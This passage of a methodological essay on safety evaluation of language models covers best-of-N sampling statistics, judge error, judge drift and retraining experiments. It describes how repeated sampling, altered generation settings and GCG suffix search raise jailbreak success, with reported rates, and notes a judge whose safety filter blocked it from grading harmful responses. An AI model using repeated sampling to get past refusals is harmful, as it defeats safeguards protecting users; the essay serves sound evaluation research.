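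The beta distribution is a flexible family of distributions for probabilities. In the third row, about two-thirds of the prompts draw harm less than once in 1,000 runs. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this family to predict the success of large attacks from small tests. For large K, their formula is:

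h_K ≈ 1 − [ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) ] × K^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α controls how quickly attacks succeed on the remaining safe prompts as attempts increase, and it depends mainly on how many prompts have a success probability close to zero. Using 100 attempts per prompt, their preferred method predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They stress that α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and prompt set, and that the prediction may fail if any of these changes.

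Rankings can also reverse as attempts accumulate. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate after 15 attempts. The same can happen with training features. Suppose a filtered model always responds harmfully to 2% of prompts and never to the rest, while an unfiltered model has a 1% chance of responding harmfully on each attempt at any prompt. The filtered model's rate is twice as high after one attempt per prompt (2% against 1%) and far lower after 100 (2% against 63%). The auditor therefore has to decide how many attempts the attacker makes before asking whether filtering helps.

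### One attempt against the best of 392

Published comparisons sometimes mix these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, while an established attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The new attack varies the settings that control how the model generates text, without changing the request.

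Huang and colleagues generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The two attacks' reported success rates therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them does not show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

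They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. Using the same 100 requests and two Llama 2 models, they generated 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make output more random), while the success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly higher for others, so the spread changed while the mean barely moved, as in the table of invented models.

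Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from an earlier study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times at high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

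### What repeated runs identify

With one run per prompt, the auditor can estimate the mean of p but not its spread. The first and last models in the table of attempts would both give harmful responses to about 1% of prompts, and adding more prompts would not distinguish them. Running each prompt twice would, because the share of prompts that draw harmful responses on both runs estimates the mean of p², which is 0.01% when the risk is even across prompts and 1% when it is concentrated.

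Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result for success at long tasks. The research organisation METR measures how often AI agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time, and finds that success falls with length. Zhao shows that the same curve can arise if an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next moment if it has not failed yet, is constant or even rises within every task, as long as some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The shape of the curve therefore can't support the conclusion, which some analysts had drawn from it, that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

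Repeated runs help separate these explanations. In Zhao's model, a parameter k is above 1 if the hazard rises during a task and below 1 if it falls. If S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, the probability that two runs both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t), so comparing the curves for one run and two runs gives k. For five leading models in one release of METR's data, the estimates were inconsistent with an average hazard that stays level or falls. In another release, the result depended on how the human completion times were obtained.

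These conclusions rest on conditions that also apply to repeated harm tests:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. Runs that a tester launches together may share a technical fault, or the settings may make the output nearly the same every time. Either would make the tasks look more different from one another than they are. Zhao therefore also compares runs from different batches.
- The choice of what to rerun must not distort the sample. In one of Zhao's calculations, an estimate of 1/k that should be 1 becomes 1.14 if the chance of including a task equals its chance of failure, and 1.73 if it equals its chance of success. A harm tester who reruns only the prompts that failed the first time would create a similar problem.
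- To interpret k as the course of a single task, the analyst must assume that a short task is like the beginning of a long one. METR's data can't test this, since each task has only one length.

Two runs per prompt do not identify h_100, the harm rate after 100 attempts, either. Each additional run identifies one more moment of the distribution of p (the mean of p, of p², of p³ and so on), and h_100 depends on the first hundred moments. With fewer than 100 runs per prompt, the auditor has to assume a shape for the distribution, such as the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use.

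A small number of runs also gives little information about any single prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a probability for each prompt and carries the uncertainty through to the summary. If an analyst starts by treating all values of p, the probability that a prompt produces a harmful response, as equally likely and then sees ten harmless responses, there is still a 57% chance that p is above 5%. After 100 harmless responses, the chance is 0.6%.

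Kher and colleagues use three summaries: the average over prompts, the worst prompt, and the number of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold. A training change could improve one of these and worsen another. They also try to save effort by rerunning the prompts they are least certain about. This worked well for tasks whose outcomes varied between runs but gave little advantage on 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini, because nearly every request had the same outcome each time it was run.

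### Whether the prompts ask for harm

All of these methods assume that a compliant response to a test prompt would be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for the 160 requests they had used in the repetition experiment. Another research group had written the requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

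Many of the requests turned out to be innocuous. The adult-content category included questions about how to use dating apps and how subscription websites charge their customers. Chouldechova and colleagues published counts only for the political category, where they found one clear violation in ten requests. Many of the political requests only asked whether the model could do something, and a model that answers "yes" has not produced any campaign material. Llama 3, whose responses they reviewed, refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

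Running the same prompts on every model does not remove this problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test prompts are harmless. Two models each respond harmfully to 5% of the other 800, but one answers 90% of the harmless prompts and the other answers 50%. If the judge counts every answer to a harmless prompt as a successful attack, the measured harm rates are 22% and 14%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how often the models answer harmless prompts.

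Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which did better on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of benign requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Including innocuous prompts in a test would therefore exaggerate the benefit of any training feature that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. An auditor can prevent this by having people check, before the test, whether complying with each prompt would meet the stated definition of harm.

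Comparing failure rates between categories of harm can mislead even when all the prompts are valid. If a model fails on 30% of prompts about crime and 10% of prompts about hate speech, the crime prompts may simply be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers have no established way to equalise difficulty between categories. They consider the comparison meaningful if both sets of prompts represent what users actually ask. The two rates then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

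## Judge error and judge drift

An auditor who runs the same prompts on every model still depends on the judge to label the responses correctly. The judge can label a harmless response as harmful (a false positive) or a harmful response as harmless (a false negative). If either mistake is more common for one group of models than for another, the auditor may attribute the resulting difference in measured harm rates to training.

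### From the true harm rate to the measured rate

Let h be the true harm rate. The judge's true positive rate, t, is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. The measured rate m is then:

m = t·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose models C and D both respond harmfully to 6% of prompts. The judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from each, but D tends to discuss a danger at length before refusing, and the judge mistakes some of these refusals for compliance. (These figures are invented.)

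| | True harm rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correctly labelled harmful | Wrongly labelled harmful | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 6% | 90% | 1% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| Model D | 6% | 90% | 6% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 11.0% |

The judge's errors account for the whole gap of 4.7 points.

If the judge has the same error rates for every model, the measured gap between two models is (t − f) times the true gap. Judge error then shrinks the measured difference but cannot create one. With t = 90% and f = 6% for all 20 models in the invented audit, the measured gap of 8 points would correspond to a true gap of 9.5 points.

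If the judge's error rates differ between groups, the measured harm rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from every model, but its false positive rate is 1% for the filtered models and 9.5% for the unfiltered ones. If both groups have a true harm rate of 5.6%, the judge will flag about 6% of responses from the filtered models and 14% from the unfiltered ones, even though filtering has no effect.

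Some studies check their results by adding random errors to the labels. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, did this 1,000 times, and its model rankings hardly changed (average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98). The paper notes that this check does not rule out systematic bias, the kind of error that separates C from D.

### Overall accuracy and rare harm

Showing that the judge is equally accurate for both models doesn't rule out bias in the comparison between them. The measured harm rate equals the true rate plus the share of responses that are false positives, minus the share that are false negatives, while accuracy depends on the sum of those two shares. For example, suppose the true harm rate is 6% and the judge classifies 96% of responses correctly. The measured rate is 2% if all the errors are false negatives and 10% if they are all false positives.

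Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second.

False positives matter most when harm is rare, because nearly all responses are harmless. At a true harm rate of 6%, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.94 points to the measured rate, while lowering the true positive rate by one point removes only 0.06. A judge that misses a tenth of harmful responses therefore distorts the measured rate less than one that wrongly flags a hundredth of harmless ones.

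*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on records of clinical actions with planted errors. If 1% of real records contained such an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% did. Repeated judgments agreed 93.4% of the time, but rerunning a judge is a poor test of accuracy because it can repeat its mistakes.

### Evidence that errors differ between models

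Chouldechova and colleagues collect several reports of judges treating models differently. One research group found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge both often labelled as harmful, an error that was rare for other models. Another group found that measured attack success fell as models gave longer responses, possibly because the judge's errors depended on length. A third found that judges favour their own output. These reports give reason to suspect that judges' error rates differ between models, but they don't provide the rates an auditor would need. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

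Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' error rates separately for two models, though the judges were labeling correctness instead of harm. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge read their reasoning without the final answer. In biology, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3 12B.

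*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one source of unequal errors. A judge marks a model's wrong answer correct when the judge would give the same wrong answer. Each judge in the study overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The same could happen with harm if, for instance, both the judge and the model treat dangerous medical advice as safe.

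Error rates also depend on the judge's instructions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, one judge missed 14 to 20 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged. When the researchers added worked examples to its instructions, the ratio fell to about five. In the same study, one judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading responses that violated human rights. An auditor who drops ungraded responses would therefore lose many harmful ones, especially from the most harmful models.

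### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for h gives the true rate:

h = (m − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives (6.34 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 6% for model C and (11.04 − 6) / (90 − 6) = 6% for model D. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the correction requires t and f to differ, since otherwise the judge's labels contain no information about harm.

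The auditor has to estimate t and f by having people label a sample of responses, usually called a calibration sample. Reusing one set of estimates for every model fails when the judge's errors differ between models. If the auditor applies C's error rates to D, the corrected rate for D is 11.3%, and the apparent gap between the two equally safe models grows from 4.7 to 5.3 points.

Fiedler derives the size of this error. If t′ and f′ are the rates borrowed from another model, then:

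error = [ h·(t − t′) + (1 − h)·(f − f′) ] / (t′ − f′)

Dividing by t′ − f′ magnifies any mismatch, especially when the judge is poor, because t′ − f′ is then small. In the biology comparison, the true difference was +4.8 points and the raw difference was −12.7. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates changed the estimate to −33.0, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval of −64 to +53, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show its sign. For Gemma, t − f was only 0.09, so the correction divided a noisy estimate by a number close to zero.

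Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates across models, but the lack of one isn't enough to justify sharing them. In mathematics, the difference in t − f was within sampling error for both judges, yet the correction with shared error rates still showed Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were almost tied.

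The same formula can test a model against a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, then lowers that rate to allow for sampling error, including uncertainty about t and f. For a limit of 10%, a judge with D's error rates would report 14.4%. With 1,000 judged responses and 500 labelled by people, a model would have to score below about 11.8% to pass at the 5% significance level. Model D's raw score of 11.0% would pass, even though it is above 10%.

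### When human labels alone are better

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. For n judged responses and a separate calibration sample with n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless responses, it is approximately:

Var = [ m(1 − m)/n + h²·t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − h)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (t − f)²

More judge labels shrink only the first term. The other two depend on how many responses people have labelled, so the auditor could ignore the judge and report the share of those responses that people found harmful. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise than the correction. By their formula, a judge that correctly labels 95% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones improves precision only if the harm rate is between about 6% and 94%. If the judge's accuracy on both kinds of response is below about 85%, the correction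 is never more precise than human labels alone. They also tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

This matters for safety audits because harm rates are often low. A judge may still be worth using if its false positive rate is very low, or if the auditor combines its labels with the human labels more efficiently.

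### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's rate on all the responses and adds a correction from a small sample that people have also labelled:

estimated h = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 500 random responses from model D and find 30 harmful, while the judge flags 55 of the same 500. The judge's rate on the sample is 5 points too high. The judge flags 11.0% of all responses, so the auditor subtracts 5 points and estimates a harm rate of 6.0%. The auditor does not need to know how many of the judge's errors are false positives and how many are false negatives.

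A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimated h = human rate + λ·(judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample)

PPI++ chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, so PPI++ avoids the instability of dividing by a small t − f. The table gives the standard errors for models C and D, in percentage points, with 500 human labels per model and unlimited judge labels.

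| Method | Model C (false positive rate 1%) | Model D (false positive rate 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.61 | 1.29 |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 0.82 |

For model D, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than human labels alone, while PPI++ still gains some precision from the judge. PPI++ was also the only method that got the direction right in Fiedler's biology comparison. But it overstated Gemma's lead, estimating 14.9 points (interval 6 to 24) when the true lead was 4.8.

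The methods differ in how the calibration sample must resemble the rest of the responses. Lee and colleagues set out the assumptions as follows.

| Method | What must be the same in the calibration sample and the full test |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | The true harm rate |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average difference between human and judge labels |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's true and false positive rates |

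A random sample of a model's own responses satisfies all three, apart from sampling error. But auditors may prefer a sample with extra harmful responses, because 500 random responses from model D contain only about 30. Suppose half the sample is harmful. The human rate on it is 50% and the judge's is 48%, so basic prediction-powered inference adds 2 points to D's measured rate and reports 13.0%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 6%, because it uses t and f and not the sample's harm rate. (An auditor who knows how the sample was drawn can also reweight it.)

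Such samples can also bias the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the extra harmful responses are especially blatant, the judge will catch a larger share of them than of harmful responses in ordinary use, and the estimate of t will be too high. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's behaviour depends only on whether a response is truly harmful, but note that length and style may also matter.

Labelling 500 responses from each of 20 models would take 10,000 human labels. The auditor needs fewer to study filtering, because that means comparing only two averages, one for the filtered models and one for the unfiltered models. Labelling 50 random responses from each model would give 500 labels per group, or 1,000 in total, which is enough to correct each group's average separately. The corrected rates for individual models would be very imprecise, but the estimated gap between the groups would not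 be biased even if the judge's errors differed between them.

### Bounds when error rates are uncertain

Without any information about the judge's errors, the measured harm rate does not narrow the range of possible true rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this even for a panel of several judges that each grade every response many times. The judges' labels might be distributed the same way for harmful and harmless responses, in which case any harm rate from 0% to 100% would fit the data. Assuming that the judges do at least as well as chance does not narrow the range either, because they might do only as well as chance.

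An auditor who can defend minimum standards for the judge can do more. If the true positive rate is at least a and the false positive rate is at most c, then:

(m − c) / (1 − c) ≤ h ≤ m / a

The lower bound is 0% if the formula gives a negative number, and the upper bound can't exceed 100%. Suppose the auditor is confident that, for every model, the judge catches at least 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags at most 5% of harmless ones. The filtered models' measured rate of 6% then implies a true rate between 1.1% and 7.5%, and the unfiltered models' measured rate of 14% implies a true rate between 9.5% and 17.5%. Ignoring sampling error, the filtered group's true rate is therefore 2 to 16 percentage points lower, even if the judge's error rates differ between the groups within those limits.

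If the false positive rate could be as high as 10%, the filtered models' harm rate would be between 0% and 7.5% and the unfiltered models' between 4.4% and 17.5%. These ranges overlap, so the auditor could no longer tell which group was safer. The ranges start to overlap at a false positive rate of about 7%, so the auditor can focus on whether the judge's false positive rate could be that high for the unfiltered models.

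Chen and colleagues apply such bounds to 1,000 responses, of which people judged 65% toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 flagged 56%, 48% and 27%, respectively. Given cautious estimates of each judge's error rates, the true rate had to lie between 46.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4, the most accurate judge, set both limits, so the other two did not narrow the range. When the researchers used only how many judges flagged each response, not which ones, the range widened to 31% to 79%.

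All three judges missed 14% of the toxic responses. Language models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes, so an auditor should not count agreement among three judges as three independent pieces of evidence.

### A judge that changes over time

Judge drift is a change in how a judge labels the same responses. Many judges are language models that a company runs on its servers, and their labels can change when the company replaces the model with a new version or an auditor's team revises the judge's instructions.

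Judge drift biases estimates of training effects in the same way as any other omitted cause. Suppose an update lowers the judge's false positive rate from 6% to 1%. The measured rate of a model with a true rate of 6% falls by 4.7 points, from 11.0% to 6.3%, although the model has not changed. If the auditor graded 8 of the 10 filtered models after the update but 2 of the 10 unfiltered ones, the imbalance is 0.6. The omitted-variable formula gives a bias of −4.7 × 0.6, or −2.8 points, and the auditor would attribute this apparent reduction to filtering.

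A regression term for release date would not remove this bias, because a judge update is a sudden change. A term for judge version could work if the auditor recorded the versions and each one graded both filtered and unfiltered models, but an unannounced update leaves no record.

### Detecting drift with anchors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a fall in scores comes from the judge or from the product it grades. The method was designed for companies that continuously score the quality of a chatbot's responses from 0 to 1.

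1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of responses, called anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average difference between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
2. During monitoring, the current judge regrades a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five new responses.
3. One statistical test checks whether the difference between judge and human scores on the anchors has moved from the baseline.
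4. Another test checks whether scores on new responses have fallen below their normal level.
5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and attributes the change to the judge or to the product.

The anchor test makes it possible to tell a change in the judge from a worse product, because the anchors and their human labels never change. A worse product therefore can't affect the anchor test, whereas a change in the judge can set off both that test and the one that monitors the product.

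Both tests have to remain valid when someone checks them after every response. They do this by keeping a running total that works like a gambler's wealth. The anchor test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has changed in a certain direction. Each regraded anchor multiplies the wealth by:

1 + λ·(baseline − new difference)

This version tests whether the judge has become harsher, and the signs reverse to test whether it has become more lenient. Both differences are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. With a bet of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.50, a new difference of 0.40 multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and one of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.95. If the judge has not changed, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten such bets, one in each direction for each of five quality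 ratings, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%.

The attribution rule allows for the anchor test being slower than the product test. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of responses after the product alarm. Li calls this number the guard window. With a window of 300, a product alarm at response 700 followed by an anchor alarm at 900 counts as a change in the judge. If the anchor alarm comes at 1,100 or never, the rule attributes the change to the product. A wider window delays attribution to the product but makes it less likely that a changed judge will be mistaken for a worse product.

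### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on two datasets, one of chatbot responses and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 responses, with a change after the first 300. The main settings used 200 anchors, with one anchor regraded for every five responses.

In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most ratings. The anchor test detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method never attributed the change to the product, but its test for product changes detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it.

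A harder test kept the same judge model but gave it stricter instructions, which lowered most of its scores. On chatbot responses, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300, compared with 91 of 120 with a window of 50. On summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the method gave the right answer with the wider window in all 120 runs in the paper's table (the abstract gives 240). In half of these runs the product had also worsened, and Li counts "judge" as the correct answer for them too. A high score therefore does not show that the method can detect a real decline in the product when the judge changes at the same time.

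Li also tried a rolling test, which the paper describes as the usual practice in industry. It compares recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, at the 5% significance level. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot responses and 67% of runs on summaries. A single test at that level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one grows when the test is repeated hundreds of times. The anchor test raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs.

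The method can fail in several ways:

- If people's standard for a good or harmful response changes, the old human labels are out of date. The anchor test still compares the judge with those labels, so it can blame a judge that has correctly adopted the new standard and miss one that has not.
- If the judge changes on only one topic, anchors on other topics dilute the signal.
- If the judge and the product change together, the rule reports only the judge.
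- If there are too few anchors, the product test can raise its alarm long before the anchor test does. With 50 anchors and an artificial change in the judge, the method wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot responses.

An auditor who adapts the method to harm labels should track false positives and false negatives separately. Suppose half the anchors are harmful, and an update raises the judge's false positive rate by 5 points and lowers its true positive rate by 5 points. The two changes cancel out on the anchors, leaving the average difference between judge and human labels the same. But for a model with a true harm rate of 6%, the measured rate rises by 4.4 points.

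Anchors also show only whether the judge has changed, not whether it is equally accurate for all models. If every anchor came from an older model, the judge could label the anchors consistently and still mislabel refusals written in a newer model's style.

### Regrading everything with one frozen judge

An auditor who has kept the responses can avoid most of this by regrading them all with a single judge, keeping its model version, instructions and settings fixed throughout. At the price Li gives for a call to the stronger judge, regrading all 20,000 responses in the invented audit would cost about $31. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixed versions for comparisons over time. A judge with downloadable weights is easier to keep fixed than one that a company may update or withdraw.

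Regrading removes the −2.8 points of bias in the drift example, because the date of the original grading no longer affects the labels. But the frozen judge's own errors remain. If its false positive rate is 1% for model C and 6% for model D, their measured harm rates will be 6.3% and 11.0% on every regrading.

A frozen judge's errors can also vary with a model's release date. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a judge's bias depends on how accurate it is relative to the model it grades, so a frozen judge may make different errors on newer models as they become more accurate than it is. To check this, the auditor still needs human labels for filtered and unfiltered models, and for older and newer ones.

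Regrading can't recover responses that nobody stored, and it doesn't change the prompts or the number of attempts behind each response. If the definition of harm has changed since the first grading, the auditor has to choose one definition and apply it to every response.

### Drift in human raters

Human labels can also drift as raters gain experience, get tired, leave the project or receive new guidelines. The ratings that Ford and colleagues collected for successive releases may have drifted in this way.

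The auditor can check for judge drift by mixing some old responses into each new batch without telling the raters which ones they are. Suppose raters labelled 10% of these responses harmful in the first phase and 14% in the second. The 4-point rise can't come from the models, because the responses are identical. Subtracting 4 points from the newer models' rate may not correct it, since the new raters may be stricter only about certain kinds of response. It is safer to have one group of raters label random samples from both phases, in mixed order and without knowing which model wrote each response.

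Drift in human labels also biases the corrected estimates, because the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference both treat those labels as the truth. If strict raters label the unfiltered models' calibration sample and lenient raters label the filtered models' sample, both methods will count the difference between the raters as part of the estimated effect of filtering.

Unlike a rater's careless errors, a new rule changes what the harm rate measures. If a policy begins to count detailed political persuasion as harmful, every model's harm rate may rise even if no model behaves differently. Li suggests relabelling the anchors from time to time to keep up with such changes. An auditor who does this should also keep the old labels, because comparing the old and new labels on the same responses shows how much of a rise comes from the new definition.

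## Changing training on purpose: retraining experiments and comparisons within one run

An auditor can accurately measure the harm rates of 20 existing models with shared prompts and a well-checked judge, but the developers chose which of those models to train on filtered data. A researcher who trains new models can make that choice instead. If the researcher trains two models from one recipe and filters the data for only one, the two can't differ in company policy, release date or planned refusal training. Exchangeability then holds by design, apart from random variation between training runs.

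König and colleagues assess research designs by four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. Statistical validity is whether an estimate is reliable given the sample size, and internal validity is whether it reflects a cause rather than just an association. External validity is whether the effect carries over to the training recipe that matters, and construct validity is whether the study's treatment and outcome are the ones the question was about. A retraining experiment has strong internal validity, but large models are so expensive to train that researchers usually have to compromise on one of the other three.

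### Designing the experiment

The researcher first has to specify what to change. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes models misbehave. They used a blocklist to find documents about AI and negative descriptions of other intelligent non-human characters, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Their filtering result is therefore the effect of removing all the flagged documents, including neutral discussion of AI.

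The researcher then has to decide what to hold fixed, because removing text either shrinks the total or requires more of something else. Tice and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing text. They kept the total at 500 billion tokens by drawing replacements from the remaining documents, so the filtered model saw some documents more than once and had only 453.5 billion distinct tokens. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of adding text. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added toxic text, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with the most toxic text also had 28% more training. Another group of models, trained with the same amount of extra clean text instead, would show how much of a difference came from the extra training.

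Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, because the seed affects details such as the order of the data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed affects harm. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions, repeating each run with five seeds and saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. With some control runs, this gave 150 checkpoints, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests.

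Fine-tuning made the models fulfil more of these requests in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest gap was for a recipe that gave a harm rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from randomness in the responses. When Fraser and colleagues ran the test five times on the same model, the results also varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

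Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. With n runs in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/n). The table shows the smallest true effect, in percentage points, that an experiment would detect four times out of five if the researcher already knew this standard deviation.

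| Training runs per group | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 63 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

These figures are pessimistic because they start from the most extreme case. Even so, a researcher would need a great many runs to confirm the 2-point effect of filtering that remained in the invented audit after adjusting for refusal training. Testing each model on more prompts would not help much. With only one run per group, the researcher can't estimate how much results vary between runs.

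Fraser and colleagues also ran a control to test whether fine-tuning weakens refusals because of what the new data contain or because any further training disturbs the model. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the same questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harm rate ended only slightly above the original model's and far below the rate after training on the datasets' answers, so the content or format of the new data explains most of the increase. A researcher studying a filter could include a similar control by removing as much text at random as the filter removes.

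Finally, the researcher has to grade the responses without the judge knowing which training condition produced them. The researcher can remove the labels, shuffle the responses from all conditions and have one frozen judge grade them together. Differences in style, such as forum slang, can still reveal the condition, so the researcher also needs human labels for a random sample from each condition. Tice and colleagues avoided using a judge by having their models choose between two prepared answers, shown in both orders. That removes judge error, but a model's choice may differ from what it would write or do unprompted.

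### Toxic text in pretraining

Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two seeds for each mixture. They then prompted the models with text from two toxicity datasets and used an automated tool, Perspective API, to rate the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100.

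They also tried several methods for reducing toxicity. The most successful was steering, which finds directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model generates text. The table gives average toxicity on Toxigen, one of the datasets.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
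| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |

Toxic pretraining data made models more toxic if they were left untreated, but less toxic if they were later trained or steered to reduce toxicity. Because the effect depends on what training or steering follows, a causal question about pretraining has to specify it. Li and colleagues think that models that have seen more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly, so later methods can target it more precisely. In support of this, simple classifiers using the models' internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan posts.

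Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and with strong steering this effect was larger for the model trained on toxic text. The result does not depend on that difference, because the model trained on 10% toxic text was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better.

The jailbreak results are less certain. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of requests to the model trained with toxic text and 46% of requests to the clean one. Each figure comes from 200 requests, so if we treat them as independent, the 7.5-point gap has a standard error of 4.9 points.

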